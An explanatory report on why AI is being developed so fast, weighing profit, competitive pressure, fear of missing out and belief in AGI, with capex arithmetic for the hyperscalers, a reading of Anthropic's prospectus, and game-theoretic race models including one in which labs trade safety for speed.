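# Why AI is being developed so fast: profit, competition, fear of missing out, and belief

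## What is to be explained, and what kinds of cause are proposed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research and engineering that aims to make machines do what requires intelligence in people. It got its name in the 1950s and advanced unevenly for decades, with a long "AI winter" between the 1970s and the early 1990s, when results fell short of expectations. Development sped up in the 2010s, and again after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which gained over 100 million users in two months.

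Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. Several leaders of AI companies say that AI is being developed faster than is safe, yet their companies continue to develop it. Different observers attribute this to expected profit, pressure from rivals or fear of missing out, the rivalry between the United States and China, or what the people involved believe and want.

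### How fast is "rapid"?

Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so computing power is a natural place to start. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing in October 2026 in *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, which Epoch AI connects with the release of ChatGPT and the model GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 chip. Epoch AI earlier reported that the total computing power available, as opposed to new sales, had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023.

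Leading models also replace one another quickly. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, though it acknowledges that GPT-4 was an outlier at its launch.

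That reading is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. Epoch counts any higher score as a new record, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The company that held the record also often broke it. By Epoch's dates, three of the six longest leads (those of o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5) ended when OpenAI itself released a higher-scoring model. A company with no close rivals might also release frequent small improvements.

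Epoch AI found that the top score on its index of model capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. For scale, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and a point on the index does not measure a set amount of useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the two models at the top of the index in November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of the institute's standard for an employee when given its own work tasks.

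*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. According to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026), American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double its average from 2009 to 2024.

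The growth of new computing capacity slowed after 2023, just as the capabilities index began to climb faster. Chips that companies bought in 2023 may have helped improve later models. Epoch notes that the faster climb also roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A motive can explain why people funded the research behind these technical advances, but not why the research worked.

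### Existence, direction and speed

Arguments about "why AI is happening" often treat three questions as one: why people build advanced AI at all, why they build this kind, and why they build it so fast. An answer to one may not answer the others.

Curiosity plausibly explains much of why the field of AI exists. The wish to build a thinking machine is older than any of the companies now spending on it. Alan Turing wrote about such machines in 1950, and a conference at Dartmouth College established the academic field in 1956, long before there were commercial chatbots. But people were curious during the AI winter as well, so curiosity alone cannot explain why the pace of development changed.

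Direction means what gets built. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, whereas a large language model can draft a contract and debug a program. The industry could have put most of its money into narrow tools like AlphaFold. Companies also differ in how they release their models. Chinese developers tend to publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run the models themselves, while the leading American labs mostly sell access. Profit might influence these choices without speeding up development. Belief in AGI might explain why labs aim to build general systems, but not why they are in such a hurry.

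This report is about why AI is being developed so fast. Explaining the pace is different from judging it, since someone can believe that profit explains all of it and still think the pace is reasonable.

### Who decides

The speed of AI development results from separate decisions by several groups. Founders and chief executives decide how large a model to train next and when to release it. Boards approve budgets and can replace the executives. Investors decide whether to keep funding a lab that spends more than it earns. Researchers, the best of whom are scarce, can take their ideas to a rival. Business customers supply or withhold revenue. Governments fund research and restrict exports of chips, and they could impose a common rule that limits the speed of every competitor at once.

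The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs. This has let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their computing power faster than the world's total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to company disclosures reported by Epoch AI. If the top labs come to use most of the world's chips, their growth will depend much more directly on how many chips the manufacturers can make.

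Companies can make similar purchases for different reasons. Klein notes that Amazon and Oracle concentrate on selling computing capacity to others, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also want it for their own AI labs. A company that rents chips to every lab can profit whichever lab wins. Within one company, a founder who expects AGI soon may care a great deal about who builds it first, while a researcher may mainly want to see whether an idea works. A phrase like "Google wants" is therefore shorthand for the outcome of bargaining among people who want different things.

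Motives determine how hard people push to develop AI, but the supply of chips, memory and electricity limits how fast they can go. In October, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### Five drivers

Here, the profit motive means developing AI because its expected returns exceed its cost, whatever rivals do. A baker with a queue out of the door opens a second shop for this reason, and she would do so even if hers were the only bakery in town. Competitive pressure means developing AI faster because that is a sound response to what rivals do or will probably do. A grocer starts opening on Sundays because he would otherwise lose customers to the grocer across the street, who is already open then, though both would rather have the day off. The baker and the grocer both have money at stake, so showing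 that a firm wants money does not show which cause is driving it. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the firm would develop AI as fast if it had no rivals.

Fear of missing out (FOMO) means going faster than one's own evidence and interests justify, because others are going faster. For example, someone might buy a flat at the top of the market because all their friends have bought one, without working out whether renting would be cheaper.

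A cultural driver is a shared belief, ideal or story that makes building AI seem good, necessary or inevitable. In some families, a similar shared expectation is why every child goes to university, though nobody remembers deciding it. A psychological driver is a personal motive such as curiosity, status, legacy or fear of regret. An unpaid amateur astronomer who stays up until three in the morning to see a comet is driven by curiosity. The two kinds of driver reinforce each other. For example, the story a community tells about AI is part of what makes building it look like a legacy worth having.

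Fear of missing out (FOMO) involves both competition and psychology. Competition triggers it, because there is nothing to miss if nobody else is acting. But attributing a decision to FOMO is also a psychological claim that fear led the decision-maker further than the evidence did.

Suppose a lab with no rivals would take twelve months to build its next model, but its best response (the choice that serves it best, given what its rivals are doing) is to take nine. If it takes seven, and nothing else hurried it, then competitive pressure accounts for three of the five months saved and fear of missing out for the other two. An outsider sees only the seven months. Even someone with full access to the lab could dispute the nine, because the best response depends on the lab's goals. Nine months might be right for an owner who cares only about market share, and eleven for one who also worries about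 an accident.

### What it takes to be a cause

A driver such as rivalry is a cause of the speed if AI would have developed more slowly without it, with everything else unchanged. The larger the slowdown, the more that driver matters. Nobody can rerun the years since 2022, so the answer is always an inference. Removing one driver could also change the others. Without rivals, a lab's investors may feel less urgency, or they may become keener to invest, since a monopolist can charge more.

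Many things pass this test, including some that few people would think to name. A fire, for example, needs both a spark and oxygen. The spark is a trigger, an event that sets off the change at a particular moment, while the oxygen is a background condition that was there all along. ChatGPT's success looks like a trigger, and the surge in chip sales in 2023 followed it. The background conditions include the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that many large language models use, and several companies rich enough to buy hundreds of thousands of chips. A trigger can explain why the pace jumped in 2023, but background conditions matter more in explaining why it is still high years later.

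The simple test fails when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose a guest leaves a party at midnight because she is tired and because the last train is about to go. She would have left for the train even if she had been wide awake, and to sleep even if the trains had run all night. Removing either reason alone changes nothing, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused her to leave. The solution is to imagine removing both reasons and then restoring each one alone. AI development may well have several sufficient causes too. If expected profit and pressure from rivals would each be enough to produce today's speed, then an agreement that ended the race would change little as long as the expected profits remained.

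Causes can also multiply each other's effects, and then there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that belief in AGI doubles the speed of development and rivalry triples it, so that together they make it six times as high. Removing the belief would cut the speed by half, and removing the rivalry would cut it by two-thirds. Those losses add up to about 117%, so a claim such as "the race accounts for 60% of the speed" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what is removed and what stays in place.

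### The main positions

Most of the explanations on offer put one driver first:

- Technology firms follow the money: they build fast because they expect AI to pay, and would slow down if they stopped expecting it.
- They are in a trap of their own making, a race in which each might prefer to go slower but cannot afford to while the others keep going.
- They sweep one another along, each treating the others' spending as proof that the spending is wise.
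- A belief in AGI leads them: the people in charge think that it is coming and that it will matter more than anything else they could build, and they would press on with thinner profits and fewer rivals.

The argument from rivalry between states is mostly the same as the argument about a race between firms, but applied to governments. The same explanation need not fit every actor, since a cloud company may be motivated by profit while the lab that rents its chips is motivated by a belief.

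## Would expected profit alone justify the spending?

The simplest explanation for the pace is that AI companies expect to make money. One way to check this is to treat a year of capital spending as a single investment and work out how much the new chips and buildings would have to earn. This calculation uses $740 billion, the top of Fitzgerald's range for 2026 spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

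### What a year of spending has to earn

Money today is worth more than the same amount later, because it can be invested in the meantime. Someone who can earn 10% a year elsewhere should pay no more than $100 now for a promise of $110 next year, and about $62 for a promise of $100 in five years. Reducing the value of future payments this way is called discounting. An investment is worth making if the discounted payments it brings in add up to more than its cost.

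Suppose two thirds of the $740 billion buys chips and related equipment that last five years, and one third buys buildings that last 20. The split is close to Alphabet's own. In the third quarter, according to remarks from its earnings call that Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If an asset costs C, lasts n years and earns the same amount every year, then at a required return of r it has to earn each year:

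C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to set the yearly payment on a loan. To earn a 10% return, the $493 billion spent on chips has to bring in about $130 billion a year, and the $247 billion spent on buildings has to bring in about $29 billion. The total is $159 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. If running costs take half of revenue, customers have to pay about $318 billion a year, or 43 cents for every dollar of capex.

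The cash needed each year, in billions of dollars, changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Life of the chips | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 201 | 227 | 255 |
| 5 years | 134 | 159 | 187 |
| 6 years | 117 | 142 | 170 |

Shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds $68 billion a year, more than twice as much as raising the required return from 10% to 15%. But nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, while Hindustan Times (2026) warns that chips bought today will soon be obsolete. Both could be right. A chip may still work after six years but earn very little because newer chips do the same job for a fraction of the price.

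The example includes some capex that has nothing to do with AI. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. But if all the new capacity opened a year late, the cash needed would rise from $159 billion to $175 billion. The example also covers only one year's spending. If the four companies spent $740 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need about $1.6 trillion in annual revenue to pay for all five rounds. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

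### The value of keeping an option open

A project that loses money by itself can still be worth doing if it makes a better project possible later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $100 million and will return cash worth $90 million today. Running it gives the company the staff, customers and power connection it needs to build a larger one in two years for $200 million. There is a one-in-five chance that AI will have improved enough to make the larger one worth $300 million. Otherwise it would be worth $100 million, and the company won't build it. The option to build the larger one is worth a fifth of the $100 million gain, or about $16.5 million after discounting, which turns a loss of $10 million into an expected gain of $6.5 million.

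This is a good reason to build before customers arrive. It is also hard to refute, because a slightly more hopeful guess about the future can justify almost any project.

Waiting can also be valuable, because chips get cheaper for the same performance and the company can see whether customers turn up. Suppose a chip costs $100 today and $75 next year, and earns $30 a year for five years whenever the company buys it. At a 10% return, buying now gains about $14, while waiting a year gains about $35 in today's money if the customers are still there. A company with no rivals could count on most of them. So expected profit might explain why a company builds a data centre, but not why it builds this year.

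On a call in October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that spreading the capital spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in", according to Fitzgerald's quotations. He may have meant that customers want the capacity now, that rivals would supply it if Amazon didn't, or both.

### The revenue so far

Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's revenue rose 39.3% in the third quarter, to $46.0 billion. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103%, to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Together, the two businesses were taking in about $114 billion a year more than twelve months earlier. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48%, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

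That is well short of $318 billion, but much of the equipment bought in 2026 had barely begun to bring in revenue, so spending from 2024 makes a fairer comparison. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion that year, which would require about $108 billion a year in revenue on the same assumptions. One year's revenue growth at two of the clouds is slightly more than that. This comparison overstates the return on the 2024 spending, though, because some of the growth came from chips installed in 2025 and 2026 and from cloud services that have little to do with AI.

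Amazon is the easiest company to test, because it publishes both revenue and profit for its cloud. Jassy projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise its annual revenue by $177 billion, from $184 billion to about $361 billion. If Amazon kept spending $220 billion a year and put two thirds of it into AWS, AWS would need about $126 billion in extra revenue to justify two years of capex. Amazon plans to spend more than that in 2027, so the real requirement is higher, but the projected increase leaves about $51 billion to cover the difference. Expected profit is therefore enough to justify what AWS is spending if Jassy's own forecast is right.

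The example's 50% margin, which is before depreciation, also looks reasonable for AWS. Its operating income in the quarter was $17.8 billion, or 39% of its revenue, after subtracting depreciation, the part of the equipment's cost that accountants charge against each year's profit. But depreciation depends on the same uncertain lifetimes. Servers that cost $60 billion reduce profit by $10 billion a year if they last six years, and by $20 billion a year if they last three.

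Meta is harder to judge, because it earns most of its money from advertising. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, an increase of about $53 billion at an annual rate. Capex of $140 billion, the middle of its range for 2026, would need to bring in about $60 billion a year. AI helps choose which advertisements people see, so some of the revenue growth probably counts toward that amount, but an outsider can't tell how much. Meta is relying on a forecast for Muse, its AI agent. On its earnings call, as quoted by Fitzgerald, Meta said that Muse needs a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let Muse turn a profit once its revenue has grown.

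The frontier labs also have revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's initial public offering. Adding this to the cloud companies' revenue would count some of the money twice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 cents of every dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $55 of it to a cloud company, Anthropic and the cloud company together report $155 in revenue, although only $100 came from a customer outside the industry.

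Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's model, Claude, and Amazon and Google own stakes in the company. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) recorded a gain of $53.4 billion outside its normal operations, mostly because its investments in Anthropic rose in value. This gain was not revenue from customers.

Some critics worry about a more serious version of the problem, in which cloud companies invest in a lab and the lab returns the money by renting their chips. Those sales would be weak evidence of outside demand. The effect seems small so far for Anthropic, which thezvi reports has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it could grow, because Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve times its current annual revenue.

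### Record spending and negative cash flow

The four companies' capex for the third quarter was more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Estimates of the total range from $207 billion (Business Standard) to just over $210 billion (Fitzgerald), partly because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow | Cloud growth | 2026 capex plan in January, July and October |
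| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $77.3bn | −$42.4bn over twelve months | 39% | $200bn, $220bn, $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn in the quarter | 103% | $175–185bn, $195–205bn, $195–205bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn in the quarter | – | $115–135bn, $130–145bn, $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | Positive | 48% | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate), $175bn, $170bn |

Amazon had a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months, according to its own release. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) puts that figure next to capex for a single quarter, which makes it easy to misread. The outflow was still growing quickly, up from $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $784 million in the second quarter, which fell to minus $2.12 billion in the third. Alphabet's outflow was partly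 due to a European Commission fine and to inventory for the AI chip systems it sells.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. Amazon earned $20.7 billion in net income in the same quarter. A baker who pays for a second shop out of her savings has negative free cash flow that year, even if both shops turn out well. Amazon also had an outflow of $23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). By September 2025 the twelve-month figure was positive again.

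The companies now need outside money. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, according to Business Standard. Meta is considering raising up to $97.5 billion, according to the French technology site Clubic's *13,4 % du capital, 60,6 % des voix* (2026).

### The October sell-off

Alphabet reported its results on 28 October. The next day its shares fell almost 13%, the worst day in its history, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in combined market value on 30 October.

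It is unclear how much investors were objecting to the capex, because Alphabet had also disappointed them on search revenue, which grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Some investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. A weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel contributed to the wider fall. Microsoft's shares, meanwhile, rose about 4% in late trading after it reported $45.2 billion of capex, although that was less than analysts had predicted. Investors seem to accept heavy spending when growth is strong and the company still has cash left over.

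An episode in July is slightly better evidence. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised the top of its planned spending range for 2026 from $190 billion to $205 billion, according to a Barron's analysis that Mint published. In October, Alphabet kept the higher range and told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had all announced their October plans before the sell-off, so those plans were not acts of defiance against it. Microsoft's $5 billion cut also came before the sell-off and was due to late deliveries. Only Amazon spoke afterwards. A few hours after Alphabet's shares fell, Amazon repeated its $220 billion plan and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Its own shares then dropped by as much as 7% in late trading.

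AktienCheck's *Meta Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market article that mentions an analyst's move of 9 November, still gave Meta's spending plan as $135–145 billion. Companies usually revise these plans when they report quarterly results, and the next results come out in early 2027, so a lack of revisions in November would mean little for any of the four companies. Contracts also limit how quickly they can cut spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had yet to begin. Plans for 2027 and beyond will therefore show more about how the companies respond to investors than the last two months of 2026.

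### Demand, and what it proves

The companies defend the spending mainly by saying that customers want more computing power than they can supply. In July, Jassy said that even $220 billion would leave Amazon short of capacity in 2026, and probably in 2027. He called Amazon's existing demand for 2028 "striking", according to Hindustan Times. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Critics such as the journalist Karen Hao say the spending makes no business sense and attribute it to ideology.

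A shortage is evidence of demand for what the companies are building, but only at today's prices. A restaurant that sells steak for $5 will have a queue every night and lose more money with every table it adds. AWS's margin suggests that Amazon isn't selling below cost, unless its chips wear out or go out of date much sooner than its accountants assume. The evidence of profitable demand is weaker for a product like Muse, which Meta says is not yet profitable.

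The shortage may also end before the equipment has paid for itself. Hindustan Times compares the boom with the telecoms investment of the late 1990s, when American companies built networks that took a decade to turn a profit. Todd Castagno of the bank Morgan Stanley estimates that capital spending could reach 38% of the companies' sales in 2026 and 45% in 2028, compared with a peak of about 32% in the dot-com era. A high ratio leaves the companies less room for error if the sales come late. It doesn't show that the investment is bad, since a company that expects sales to double should build ahead of them.

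Some of the demand also comes from the labs. Anthropic's commitment to buy about $800 billion of computing power looks like firm demand to a cloud company, but Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. A cloud company's profit forecast therefore depends partly on how profitable it expects the labs to be.

### Who can overrule the spenders

If a company spends despite investors' objections, its leaders may want something other than profit. Meta is the obvious case to examine because its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns 13.4% of the company but controls 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Most of his shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet also has non-voting shares, which let it raise money without weakening its founders' influence.

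In October, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, mainly to pay for AI. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, expects Meta to need hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. A committee of directors proposed that Zuckerberg's extra votes should lapse in cases such as his death or departure. He refused the proposal and said he wouldn't support a large sale of shares that reduced his voting control. Ordinary shareholders had no vote on the plan, because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, as Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) notes.

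Zuckerberg's control wasn't in immediate danger. Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his voting majority, according to a filing described in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). The new shares would also help him pay a proposed California wealth tax without giving up votes, so AI was not the only reason for them.

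Voting control of this kind lets a founder pursue goals other than profit, mostly at other shareholders' expense. Suppose a project costs Meta $10 billion and will return $9 billion in today's money. Shareholders lose $1 billion, of which Zuckerberg's share is $134 million. If leading in AI is worth more than that to him personally, he might go ahead. But he also loses $13.4 billion for every $100 billion that Meta wastes, which is a strong reason to care about returns. The ownership figures show that he could put something else ahead of profit, but not that he has done so.

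A longer horizon would look much the same to an outside observer. An investor who insists on a 15% return needs the $740 billion to bring in $187 billion a year, while a founder who accepts 5% needs only $134 billion a year. If both expect $150 billion a year, the investor will call the project wasteful and the founder will call it sound, even though both care only about money and agree on the facts.

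Amazon and Microsoft make founder control look less important. Both give each share one vote, and neither has a founder with a majority of the votes, yet Amazon plans to spend more than Meta or Alphabet. Scattered shareholders rarely overrule a board, so the managers of these companies may have nearly as much freedom as Zuckerberg. Hoffman (2026) argues in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them* that only shareholders can end the spending. Their most practical way to do this may be to raise the companies' cost of capital. When a company's share price falls, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, which matters much more now that Alphabet and Meta plan to raise money by selling shares.

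### What Anthropic tells its investors

A lab has to make money on its models, unlike a company that rents out chips, and Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence of whether a lab can. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading statements in a prospectus, so its accounts deserve more trust than a forecast in an interview, though a prospectus is also meant to sell shares.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). For every dollar of revenue, it spent about $2 on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55 cents a year later. It made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June 2026, though it had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. Its net loss for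 the half-year was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

These figures don't show how much any one model earned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trains a model for $1 billion, and the model brings in $3 billion the following year after running costs. That same year, the lab spends $4 billion training the next model. Its accounts show a loss of $1 billion, although the first model earned three times its training cost. The lab could stop training and collect the profits, but only for as long as customers stayed with the old model. If they would leave within months, training the next model is closer to a running cost than to an optional investment.

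Anthropic's customers could leave fairly easily, since most of them pay for what they use. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which would be very high in most industries but was less than investors were used to. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and mentions that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, the return on a new model depends on what other labs have released as well as on how good the model is.

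Anthropic's case for future returns goes well beyond selling today's models. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low. Most of that impact would presumably go to the people and companies that use AI, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a lab could earn. On thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

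## How does rivalry make firms go faster than they would alone?

Economists use models called contests to study the kind of rivalry that Anthropic describes to its investors. In a contest, people spend money or effort to improve their chance of winning something that only one of them can have. The simplest contests can be worked through by hand.

### A contest for a prize

Suppose N firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends 10 while its rivals together spend 30 wins a quarter of the time. The economist Gordon Tullock made this form of contest well known in 1980. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

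100 × x / (x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending costs 1 and adds 100 × Y / (x + Y)² to the expected prize, so the firm should keep spending until that gain falls to 1. The firms are alike, so each spends the same amount in the end, which makes Y equal to (N − 1)x and the total equal to Nx. The condition becomes 100 × (N − 1)x / (Nx)² = 1, and therefore

x = 100 × (N − 1) / N²

Two firms spend 25 each, and three spend 22.2 each. Although each firm spends less as more join, total spending rises from 50 with two firms to 66.7 with three and 90 with ten. Expected profit per firm falls from 25 to 11.1 and then to 1.

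The prize stays the same size however much the firms spend, so they would all gain if each spent less. If two firms both cut their spending from 25 to 12.5, each still wins half the time, and its average profit rises from 25 to 37.5. But a firm that cuts alone wins only a third of the time, and its average profit falls to 20.8. Once both have cut, either could go back to spending 25, win two thirds of the time and make an average of 41.7.

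In a contest, a firm with no rivals would spend almost nothing because it would win anyway. This overstates the effect of rivalry in the AI industry, where customers pay for better AI models and a lone lab would still have a reason to develop them. The contest isolates the part of a firm's return that comes at its rivals' expense, which economists call business stealing. Rivalry speeds up development more when that part is large.

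### From spending to speed

In a patent race, the first firm to succeed takes the prize, so firms spend money to succeed sooner. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes a single investment at the start, which gives it a constant chance of success from then on. If a firm's success rate is h per year, its rivals' rates add up to a, and it discounts the future at a rate of r, then a prize of V is worth V × h / (h + a + r) to the firm today.

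Suppose the prize is 100 and the discount rate is 10%. A firm can choose a slow project, which takes two years on average (h = 0.5), or a fast one, which takes one year (h = 1). For a lone firm, the fast project raises the value of the prize from 83.3 to 90.9, a gain of 7.6. With one rival, the gain is 17.0 if the rival chose the slow project and 16.4 if it chose the fast one. If the fast project costs 12 more, a lone firm will choose the slow one, but two rivals will both choose the fast one.

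The lone firm succeeds after two years on average, while the two rivals produce a first success after six months. Two firms with slow projects would produce a first success after one year, so only the further cut to six months comes from the firms speeding up in response to each other. With four firms, only two would find the fast project worth its cost, but the first success would come even sooner, after about four months.

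Firms may also hurry to pre-empt a rival, acting first to take customers or deter it from entering the market. In the earlier example of a chip that costs $100 today and $75 next year, buying now gained about $14 and waiting gained about $35, as long as the customers were still there. The firm should buy now if it thinks a rival has more than about a 60% chance of taking all of them first.

When each firm wants to launch before the other, the launch date can keep moving earlier. In an invented example, the first firm to launch a product earns 50 if it launches in year five, 40 in year four, 25 in year three and 10 in year two, while the second firm earns 10 whenever it launches. A lone firm would wait until year five. With two firms, each would rather launch a year before the other, until they reach year two, when being first earns no more than being second. The first launch comes three years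 earlier than it would with a lone firm, and the firms give up most of the profit.

In later models, including those of Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983, firms can watch each other's progress. A firm that falls far behind may give up, and the leader can then slow down. Rivalry should therefore speed firms up most when they are close together. The frontier labs have been close, at least judging by the quick turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index.

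### Giving up safety to win

Firms can also go faster by skipping precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The chance that the winning team's AI is safe equals that team's level of caution, and if the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing.

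A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between them. Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader's caution, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is s, the follower can win only with a caution below s − 0.3, so winning is worth at most s − 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, so the follower has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most 0.3 / e. If the teams care only about winning (e = 1), the leader must keep its caution down to 0.3 to deter the follower, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the chance is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

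Enmity can be commercial, since the loser may miss out on profits. But a founder who thinks AGI would be dangerous in anyone else's hands, or who badly wants to be the one who builds it, also has high enmity. So an apparent effect of competition may depend on the competitors' beliefs and ambitions.

### Would each slow down if the others did?

Suppose each of the two firms in the contest must either race by spending 25 or slow down by spending 12.5. The first two columns of figures show a firm's expected profit when racing is harmless. The other two show its expected profit when there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize if either firm races.

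| This firm | No danger, rival races | No danger, rival slows | 20% risk, rival races | 20% risk, rival slows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 25.0 | 41.7 | 15.0 | 28.3 |
| Slows | 20.8 | 37.5 | 14.2 | 37.5 |

Without the danger, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to slow down achieves nothing unless something enforces it, because each firm would gain by breaking it even if it knew the other would keep it.

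The danger makes this an assurance game, in which a firm should still race if its rival races but should slow down if its rival slows down. In this example, a firm should slow down if it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that its rival will. If the risk of disaster were 10%, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

When the risk is below 6.25%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when it is above 25%, each would slow down even if the other raced. Disagreement about the risk can be enough to keep a race going. A firm that believes the risk is 2% will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that believes it is 20% will then race too, because the first firm won't stop.

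At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

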